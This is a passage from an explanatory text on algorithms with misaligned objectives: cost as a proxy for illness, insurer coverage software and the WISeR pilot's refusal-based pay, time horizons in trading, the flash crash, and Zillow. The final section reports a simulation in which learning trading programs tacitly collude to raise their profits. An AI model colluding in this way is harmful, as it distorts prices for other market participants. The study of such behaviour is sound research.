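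For a care-management tool, the acceptable outcome might be having three or more chronic conditions, and the unacceptable outcome might be ranking among the most expensive tenth of patients. A tool trained on cost would probably not pass the test. The test can only check for an unacceptable outcome that someone already suspects, and a failure to pass is inconclusive. In Coston's demonstration on university admissions, the test showed that an algorithm predicted acceptable outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race.

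### Better targets and their flaws

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

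Later work suggests that developers can detect the problem with much less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested the tool AEquity on the records of 1,024 patients. The test showed a racial difference among high-risk patients when the target was cost, but no significant difference when it was chronic conditions.

Counting chronic conditions has a similar weakness to counting costs, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. In a diabetes example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed the disease underestimated the risk for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The chronic-conditions model in Obermeyer's study may therefore still have ranked some Black patients too low.

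Developers can try to correct for missing diagnoses. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) tested a model that accounts for how poor access to care affects whether people with diabetes are diagnosed. It predicted who had diabetes better than ordinary models trained on diagnoses. One of those ordinary models became less accurate when it was also given patients' insurance status. The researchers could compare the models' accuracy because their data showed who really had diabetes. A hospital without such data would have to rely on its assumptions about how access affects diagnosis.

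Instead of cost, a hospital could predict emergency visits and unplanned admissions, as the model in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) does. These are closer to the crises that care management tries to prevent. But they still measure the use of care, and poor access can increase them even as it lowers cost, because someone without a regular doctor may go to the emergency department instead. Black patients in Obermeyer's study made more emergency visits than white patients but fewer ordinary outpatient visits. If a programme provides better access to a regular doctor, choosing people who lack one may be an advantage. The BE-FAIR model's predictions also fitted some groups better than others, with Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients making more emergency visits than white patients with the same prediction.

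Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients benefit most from extra care, because some very ill patients gain little from an extra nurse. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term *omitted payoffs bias* for cases where people care about things that a model's target does not fully capture. To learn who benefits, a hospital could offer places in a care program to a random selection of eligible patients and compare their later health with that of the others. This is slower and more expensive than training a model on old records.

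Models that warn of a particular illness raise similar questions. Hospital records may show when a doctor first suspected the illness, assessed the patient for it, treated it or wrote it down. A model trained on signs of a doctor's suspicion may only repeat what the doctor already thinks. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes that developers state which of these events they count as recognition of the illness, and repeat their analysis with reasonable alternatives. It also proposes that reviewers judge cases using only the records available at the time.

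### The response of regulators

The study did not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Obermeyer and colleagues reported that they were working unpaid with the manufacturer on better prediction targets for a future version.

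US rules forbid hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through the tools they use in patient care. Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools with inputs such as race, sex or age, according to a letter from the US health department (HHS), *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2025). A court has since struck down the wider rule's gender-identity provisions, but HHS (2026) says the core protections remain in effect.

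The additional duty would apply to Impact Pro, which uses age and sex. But one check the letter suggests is whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race. Impact Pro would pass this check because it doesn't use race, and the hospital would learn nothing about the tool's target.

Another federal rule might have helped buyers notice the problem. From January 2025, certified health record software had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, including its intended use, training data and known limits (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). A hospital could have used this information to ask why a tool for finding sick patients was trained on their bills. The government abolished the requirement in October 2026 in a package intended to save $1.55 billion in compliance costs (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut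 $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the package takes effect in late December, 60 days after publication (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026).

### Whether cost was the right target after all

UnitedHealth responded to the criticism by saying that its cost model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". Hospitals used the software under contracts that gave them some of the financial risk of their patients' care, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) acknowledges that some developers use cost as a proxy for need, while others want to find expensive patients.

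Obermeyer and colleagues say that the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and hospitals used it to decide who got extra care. Cost was therefore a proxy for need. Predicting cost would be appropriate if an insurer only wanted to forecast its bills.

Total cost is also a poor target for saving money. A patient who takes an expensive drug for life will get a high score, although extra nursing care cannot reduce that cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes mainly prevent crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An operator who wanted savings should therefore have predicted avoidable costs. The patients selected by a model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5 per cent of those costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total costs, and included about 50 per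 cent more Black patients. The figure for a model trained on chronic conditions was 18.2 per cent, so a hospital that ranked patients by illness would have lost little compared with ranking them by total cost.

These figures show which patients had avoidable costs, though the programme might not have prevented all of those costs equally well. They still suggest that the hospital's financial interest was largely compatible with its patients' medical needs. Financial interest and medical need conflict more directly when an insurer can save money by refusing to pay for treatment.

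## Payment incentives in decisions on medical coverage

*Medicare* is the US government's health insurance for people who are disabled or at least 65 years old. In *traditional Medicare*, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Members can instead join *Medicare Advantage*, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount per member to provide the benefits. The insurer gains money if a member's care costs less than that amount and loses money if it costs more.

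Software now plays a part in coverage decisions in both Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth, a large Medicare Advantage insurer, uses a program called nH Predict for patients in nursing facilities. In January 2026, the government began a pilot in traditional Medicare in which technology companies review requests for treatment and earn a share of the money Medicare saves.

### Whose aim the system serves

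Suppose an insurer's program ends payment for some nursing stays too early, which harms the patients and saves the insurer money. One argument holds that this is not a specification failure:

1. A specification failure is a gap between what a system's makers wanted and what they told it to pursue.
2. The insurer, which commissioned the program, wanted to spend less.
3. The makers told the program to reduce spending, and it did.

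If so, the problem was a conflict between the patients' interests and the insurer's, not a faulty specification. Better engineering would not help the patients, because a more accurate program would only find more stays to cut.

The opposing argument starts from what the insurer promised:

1. When an operator promises people a service and uses a system to deliver it, the promise determines what the system is for.
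2. The insurer promised to pay for medically necessary care.
3. The makers gave the program an objective, such as lower spending or shorter stays, that it can meet by cutting off necessary care.

On this view the specification is wrong even if everyone at the insurer is pleased with the results.

The two sides can agree on everything the program did and still disagree about what it was meant to do. If the operator's wishes decide this, a specification failure is hard to establish, because an insurer can always say afterwards that it wanted the savings. Its finance director and medical director may also have wanted different things. The insurer's promise to patients is at least in writing, but people dispute what "medically necessary" means. Saving money is also part of Medicare Advantage's public purpose. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to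 Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress designed the scheme partly to reduce spending, and that the government expects insurers to prevent unnecessary treatment. Taxpayers have no reason to object to a program that ends a stay when the patient no longer needs it.

Where an operator has made a promise, that promise seems the better standard for judging its system. An insurer has accepted money in return for specific cover, whereas the college in Passi and Barocas's example, which split a needy student's scholarship to attract wealthier applicants, had not sold the needy student anything. Without any promise, it is more accurate to say that the system works and that its operator's interests conflict with other people's.

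### What nH Predict forecasts

After leaving hospital, an older patient may need weeks of nursing or physiotherapy in a *skilled nursing facility*. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, reviews such stays for UnitedHealth and other insurers. According to the account of the lawsuit in Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (2023), naviHealth's program nH Predict compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients, using diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. UnitedHealth Group says the program's outputs include the progress a patient may make, the help they will need at home, their risk of returning to hospital and the number of days they are likely to stay in the facility.

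A forecast based on how long similar patients stayed may differ from how long a particular patient needs. Suppose ten similar patients needed stays of 8, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 26 and 32 days. The average is 17, and a program that cannot tell the patients apart can do no better than forecast 17 days for each. If the insurer treats the forecast as a limit, four patients lose a total of 28 days of care, including 15 for one patient. The limit also makes the forecast look more accurate, because it brings the recorded stays closer to 17 days. Past stays, like medical costs used as a stand-in for illness, partly reflect what somebody was willing to pay for.

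naviHealth's managers reportedly did set a target of this kind. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, cites reporting by the news outlet STAT on internal documents, which included a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. The plaintiffs allege that the company even dismissed some, according to FindLaw.

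One per cent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for differences between patients. If it applied to an average across patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer only if others left sooner.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict does not decide coverage. It says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, and that they can approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator is unsure whether a patient still qualifies, the company says, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, reviews the case individually against Medicare's criteria without relying on the forecast.

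The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to check whether a patient still needs the facility, although they make the final decision on the schedule. At each check, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers it to a medical director. The forecast can therefore affect refusals even if no physician sees it. A patient with a forecast of 14 days might face a check in the second week, while an equally ill patient with a forecast of 30 days might not face one until the fourth. A coordinator with a 1 per cent target would also have a reason to refer the case instead of extending the stay.

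### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Gene Lokken, 91, had broken his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to the complaint, as Payerchin summarises it, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility that July. His family appealed several times, lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care, but UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20. His wife appealed and won, but the company again refused to pay after 40 days.

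These are allegations. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies any liability but admits that Lokken had the fractures, that somebody appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover his later care.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court will decide whether they did. It will not decide whether Lokken needed more days in the facility or whether the other refusals were medically correct.

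The plaintiffs' claim for damages relies on the same reasoning. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a clinician review they did not get.

In a March 2026 *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. She also ordered it to produce documents on staff evaluation and pay, and on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth had objected that ordinary profit maximisation is not evidence of bad faith, which resembles the argument that harm is not a failure if it serves the operator. Elkins did not rule on whether the objection was legally correct,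 but she found the expected savings directly relevant. She did not require the company to disclose the program's source code.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a serious reason for suspicion, but it does not isolate the effect of nH Predict. naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019 with its own staff and procedures, so refusals might have risen without any software.

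No court has found that nH Predict decides coverage, and Elkins left that question for later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet agreed to treat the case as a class action on behalf of other members. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court gave the plaintiffs' experts more time and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. It also let UnitedHealth add to its defence.

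### The "90 per cent error rate"

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it is wrong 90 per cent of the time. The figure comes from appeals against refusals, which patients allegedly won more than nine times in ten. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that UnitedHealth knew of this error rate and kept using the program because only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. The company denies both allegations.

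Suppose UnitedHealth refuses 100,000 requests. If patients appeal 0.2 per cent of the refusals, there are 200 appeals, and if 90 per cent succeed, 180 refusals turn out to be wrong. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800. If all of those were right, the share of wrong refusals is 0.18 per cent. If all of them were wrong, it is 99.98 per cent. In general,

share of refusals that are wrong = 0.0018 + 0.998 × *u*

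where *u* is the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. If *u* is 10 per cent, the total is 10.2 per cent, and if *u* is 50 per cent, the total is 50.1 per cent. The result of the appeals makes almost no difference.

Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone refused coverage, so generalising from them introduces *selection bias*. Those with a strong case and a supportive doctor have more reason to appeal, which would make the 90 per cent figure too high for refusals in general. But appealing also takes energy and often a relative who can handle the paperwork, so some of the worst decisions may go unchallenged because they affect confused patients with no family.

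Appeals are also an imperfect test of whether a refusal was wrong. A patient may win because the doctor sent in records that the first reviewer never had. Lokken lost his appeals, so a calculation based on appeals would count the refusal at the centre of the lawsuit as correct. Even a reliable figure for wrong refusals would cover the whole procedure, including the physicians' decisions. It would not isolate the error of a program that forecasts length of stay, which is measured by how many days the forecast is off.

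The 0.2 per cent is doubtful too. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, contains the same figure, so it probably does not come from a count of UnitedHealth's own refusals. Potter quotes national figures for 2023 from the health research organisation KFF on *prior authorisation*, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million decisions and refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded.

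That appeal rate is 60 times the one in the lawsuits, although KFF's figures cover many kinds of treatment and may not match those for nursing stays. With 12 per cent of refusals appealed and 80 per cent of those reversed, at least 9.6 per cent of refusals, or about 307,000 requests a year, were wrong by the standard of the appeals. The share would be 97.6 per cent if every refusal that was not appealed was also wrong, so the true proportion of mistaken refusals can't be determined from the national figures.

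An insurer could estimate fairly cheaply what proportion of its refusals were wrong. It would select refusals at random, whether or not anyone had appealed, and have independent physicians judge each case from the records without knowing the original decision. With 400 cases, the sampling margin of error would be at most about 5 percentage points.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

UnitedHealth's main defence is that a physician makes every refusal. But a physician's approval may not mean much if the physician has no time to read the file. Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit in California over a system called PxDx. According to Potter, the plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

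California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision that care is not medically necessary. It also forbids insurers from using software that bases such decisions solely on group data, which would rule out a refusal based only on how long similar patients stayed. Humanoid Liability's *AI healthcare claim denial litigation*, an undated web page, reports that 19 states were considering laws after California's. State laws may do little for Medicare Advantage members, since federal law has overridden most of the state-law claims in the Lokken case.

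### How the WISeR pilot pays its contractors

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model on 1 January 2026. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to last six years. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorisation, but doctors in these states must now either request it for certain treatments or have the bill reviewed before Medicare pays. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and *skin substitutes*, which are coverings for severe or long-lasting wounds. A technology company in each state handles the requests and may use AI to do so.

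CMS chose these treatments because some have a history of fraud and because an unnecessary operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) describes prior authorisation as one of the few tools insurers have for limiting the use of care. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the treatments in 2024.

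The unusual part is the payment. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, contractors receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, and earn nothing unless they reduce wasteful care. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the basis of the payment as "averted expenses" from requests that did not lead to a paid claim, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. In simplified form, a refusal that lasts earns the contractor

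*s* × *P* × *q*

where *s* is its percentage, *P* is what Medicare would have paid and *q* is an adjustment for quality. An approval earns nothing. A nerve stimulator cost Medicare an average of $17,200 in 2024, including the other payments for the same visit. If *s* were 10 per cent and there were no adjustment, refusing one would earn $1,720. CMS pays the regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, so they have no such reason to refuse.

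The formula does not distinguish a patient who never needed the treatment from one who needed it and gave up. CMS relies on three main safeguards to tell the two apart.

Software can approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. This is sensible because a mistaken refusal would hurt the patient. But the clinician works on behalf of a company that earns money from refusals, and may also be inclined to trust the software's recommendation. This tendency, called automation bias, has also been found in face recognition.

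A contractor loses its payment for a refusal if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal. If people appealed 12 per cent of wrong refusals, as they do with refusals in Medicare Advantage, and always won, contractors would still keep 88 per cent of what they earned from wrong refusals. The true share could be higher, because people can appeal only against a denied claim, and there is no claim until the treatment has taken place, so a patient who goes without treatment cannot appeal. But the doctor can resend the request as often as necessary, at the contractor's expense, and can ask to discuss it with another clinician.

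**Quality adjustment.** CMS audits contractors' decisions, cuts the pay of those that make inaccurate ones and can remove the worst from the pilot. This is the only one of the three that could penalise a contractor for refusing a patient who then took no further action. Its effect depends on what share of refusals CMS checks and how much pay it deducts. If CMS checked one refusal in 50, it would have to deduct at least 50 times the contractor's gain for each wrong refusal it found to cancel the incentive, or at least $86,000 for the stimulator.

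CMS says the pilot does not change what Medicare covers, so its stated aim is to stop wasteful care while still paying for the rest. If a contractor earns more by refusing covered care, its incentive conflicts with the aim of the agency that hired it. Even someone who thinks only the operator's aim counts could call this a specification failure, with the faulty objective in the contract rather than the software.

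CMS has also found a way to save money without refusing any requests. Skin substitutes accounted for 83 per cent of national spending on the targeted treatments in 2024, mainly because their prices had risen sharply. In January 2026, CMS replaced an average price of $1,470 per square centimetre with a standard rate of $127.28 for most uses. KFF expects the change to save far more than the pilot. The new rate also cuts by about nine-tenths what a contractor can earn by refusing a skin substitute, which makes refusing pain treatments relatively more profitable. Nationally, 86 per cent of patients who had one of the targeted treatments in 2024 had a treatment for pain.

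### The government's letters and the released records

CMS was soon unhappy with several contractors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot and obtained letters that CMS had sent to four of the six between January and March. Hanson reports what they contained:

| Contractor | State | Complaint from CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three |
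| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusals that raised questions |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. The release contained no written replies from the other two.

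Most of these complaints concern slow or missing paperwork, a problem that a new contractor could have under any payment formula. Only the letter to Virtix raises the possibility that a contractor was refusing too much, and in that letter CMS asked questions without announcing a finding. The letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care.

EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October. Cohen writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (2026) that the first batch, which includes contracts, status reports and doctors' complaints, shows widespread delays and refusals and contains reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia use the second batch in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (2026) to argue for stronger legal limits on automated decisions by government. EFF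 is a campaign group and a party to the lawsuit. Complaints are good evidence that something went wrong for particular people, but, like appeals, they cannot show how often it happened.

The delays are better documented. In April, 16 hospitals in Washington told their state association that treatments they used to complete in about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for years to get injections in his spine. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Curry learned on arrival in February that he now needed approval, and had to come back about a month later. He got his injection, so a count of refusals would not include his extra month of back pain or the second trip.

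The pilot may not last its six years. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted for congressional review the document that launched the pilot. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a bill in June to stop the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

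### The fall in treatment

The best evidence on the pilot's effects is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country before and after January. In the first half of 2026, patients in the pilot states had 15 per cent fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap narrowed after the first three months.

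Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the unadjusted changes:

| Treatments | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted treatments | −22% | −4% |
| Treatments planned for the pilot but left out | −2% | +5% |

The last row is a check on the others. If something besides the pilot, such as a shortage of specialists, had reduced treatment in these states, use of the treatments left out of the pilot should have fallen too. The change in their use was not statistically significant, which supports the view that the pilot caused the other falls. But their use still ended up about 7 per cent lower relative to other states, which could be chance or a sign that the pilot accounts for slightly less of the other falls than it seems to.

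The effect on traditional Medicare patients could also be larger than the reported figures. Levin-Scherz notes that the records included people who were not on Medicare, and the rules do not apply to them. If traditional Medicare patients received half of the injections and nobody else's care changed, a 15 per cent fall overall would mean a 30 per cent fall among traditional Medicare patients.

None of this shows whether patients were better or worse off. Suppose that without the pilot, 100 patients would have had an injection and it would have helped 60 of them. With the pilot, the number of injections falls by 15.

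| Injections prevented | Patients helped | Injected without benefit | Total injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Only those without benefit | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Both kinds in proportion | 51 | 34 | 85 |
| Only those that would have helped | 45 | 40 | 85 |

The contractor's pay depends on the saving from a 15 per cent fall in spinal injections, and that saving is the same whether or not the injections would have helped. If they would not have helped, the reviews spare patients a needless procedure and save money. But if the patients in most pain are the least able to make a second journey, the reviews may prevent useful injections and leave those patients in pain. Neprash said that the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

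The narrowing gap is just as hard to interpret. Doctors may have learned what the contractors wanted to see and resumed treating the same patients as before, with more paperwork. Barnett suspects something like this and wonders whether the extra work is worth what may be a small change in who gets care. Some injections missing from the first three months may also have taken place in the next three, once the backlogs cleared.

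Finding out would require individual patients' records, starting with their requests for care. Researchers could follow people whose requests contractors refused or delayed and compare their pain, mobility, opioid use, emergency visits and later operations with those of similar patients in other states. If the refused care was useless, the people in the first group should do no worse. Independent clinicians could also judge a random sample of refusals and approvals, as was done with the Medicare Advantage refusals.

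CMS may soon make another useful comparison possible, because it plans to exempt doctors whose requests contractors nearly always approve. To do so, it must set a minimum approval rate. Doctors just above and just below that rate probably treat similar patients, but only those below it would still need permission. If patients of the doctors just above the rate had more injections but no less pain than patients of those just below, the reviews were probably preventing treatment that did little good.

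## Short time horizons in financial algorithms

A contractor in the Medicare pilot can earn money from a refusal before anyone knows whether the patient needed the treatment. Financial firms have a similar problem when gains come immediately and losses come later or only rarely. The *time horizon* of an objective or performance measure is how far ahead it counts consequences. Critics say that financial algorithms have horizons that are too short, so the software collects small, quick gains and exposes its owner or the whole market to larger losses.

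### Horizons in objectives and in reviews

Some trading programs use *reinforcement learning*, which means that they learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, such as the profit on each trade. Their designers usually have them maximise a discounted total,

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The weights 1, *γ*, *γ*² and so on add up to 1/(1 − *γ*), which is called the *effective horizon*. It is 20 steps if *γ* is 0.95 and 100 steps if *γ* is 0.99. The horizon is not a sharp limit, since at 0.95 about 36 per cent of the weight still falls after the first 20 steps.

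Suppose a trade brings a gain of 20 now and a loss of 2,000 after 100 steps. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.95, the loss counts as only about 12, so the program makes the trade. With *γ* at 0.99, the loss counts as about 732, so the program does not make the trade. A step may be a second or a month, so how far ahead the program looks in calendar time depends on the length of a step as well as on *γ*.

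A performance review also has a horizon, which is the period it covers. Suppose a strategy has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of losing 2,000, and otherwise gains 1. On average it loses about 1 a day. A review covering up to 2,000 days shows a profit only if none of them was a losing day.

| Length of review | Chance that it shows a profit |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 90% |
| 250 days, about a year of trading | 78% |
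| 1,000 days | 37% |
| 2,000 days | 14% |

A firm that tries this strategy with ten traders and keeps those in profit after 100 days will probably keep nine of them.

Raising the discount factor would not help in this case. The strategy has the same expected loss every day, so a program given the correct odds would reject it at any *γ*. The reviewers misjudge it because they have too few days of results, and a program that learns from 100 days of data can make the same mistake. A longer horizon in the objective helps with costs that come late, but rare losses require longer records or another way to estimate the odds.

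### The flash crash of May 2010

The best-known accident with a trading program did not involve machine learning. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of the official report, which gives this account. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

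At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the group was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to the report, as quoted by TraderPlanet, the group used a program with a fixed target of 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would last.

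The rule made the program sell faster when the market was busier. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 900 a minute and needs about 83 minutes to sell 75,000. If volume rises to 40,000 a minute, it sells 3,600 a minute and finishes in about 21 minutes. This would make sense if heavy trading meant that many people wanted to buy.

During the panic on 6 May, trading volume often failed as a proxy for *liquidity*, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the CFTC, said that much of the volume came from high-frequency traders and other market makers passing contracts back and forth within seconds, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. The sale needed buyers who would hold the contracts for longer.

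More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. Most of the fall was later reversed, but investors who had sold at the bottom could lose badly.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, disputed the emphasis on this one sale. CME Group (2010) said the sale was a genuine hedge that made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was under way. These figures are a weak defence, because the program's rule kept its share near 9 per cent, and if four-fifths of the volume was traders passing contracts to one another, the sale would equal 45 per cent of the rest.

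In an earlier sale of this size, the fund group combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the crash was "a case of sloppy order execution". The earlier sale supports his view, because the group had a safer method and chose another on a day when traders were already nervous.

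The program did have a short horizon in one sense. It used data from the previous minute and did not account for how its own sales would affect the price in the next. But it had no reward to discount, so the short horizon did not come from designers setting a discount factor too low. The crash is good evidence that a simple rule can do harm quickly, though we can learn little from it about what learning systems would do.

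### Zillow's losses on houses

Zillow Group, an American property website, bought homes through its Zillow Offers business and tried to resell them at a profit, which required estimating what each home would sell for later. In the third quarter of 2021, it wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It decided to close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its staff.

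The obvious explanation is poor forecasting. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Michigan Public, 2021). The company bought 9,680 homes in the quarter, so the write-down came to about $31,000 per home. If so, the algorithm was not capable enough, because its forecasts were meant to cover the right horizon, the months until resale, but were wrong.

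Management pressure could explain why the error cost so much. Revenue from the business had grown by 531 per cent in a year, to $1.17 billion, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in a single quarter but sold only 3,032. It also lacked the capacity to complete resales on time, so some slipped into the next quarter. An average error of $31,000 on 1,000 homes would have cost about $31 million, a tenth of the actual write-down. Zillow was buying homes faster than it could sell them, but these figures do not show whether managers pushed staff to accept prices that the forecasts did not support.

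A short review period may also have contributed. House prices had soared during the pandemic, and rising prices hide overpayment. Suppose a company pays $315,000 for a house worth $300,000. If the market rises by 8 per cent before the resale, the house sells for $324,000 and the purchase looks like a success. If the market stays flat, the company loses $15,000. It is therefore hard to tell from a year of good results in a rising market whether a buyer can value houses.

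The decision to close is the clearest sign of a short horizon. Barton said that expanding Zillow Offers would cause "too much earnings and balance-sheet volatility". An owner who cared only about the average result over ten years could tolerate volatile quarters if the average was positive and the money did not run out. Zillow had reason to doubt that the average would be positive. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, presumably because it had already agreed to buy many of them. ZDNet also reports that the business needed a great deal of capital. Poor forecasting and growing too fast explain the losses better than any short-sightedness in the software.

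### Trading programs that learn to collude

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates trading by programs that learn. Two programs trade a new asset each period, and both are given its end-of-period value in advance. If the asset is worth more than its usual price, the programs buy it and keep the difference. Each extra unit they buy raises the price, which reduces the profit of both. If each program ignores the other's loss, they buy so much that both would earn more if both bought less.

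The programs cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate. Each one keeps an estimated value for every size of trade in every situation, where a situation consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After a trade, the program updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *γ* × best estimate in the next situation)

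Here *α* is how quickly each program replaces old experience with new. Dou and colleagues set *α* at 0.01 and *γ* at 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 periods. The programs choose trades at random at first, then increasingly choose the trade with the highest estimate.

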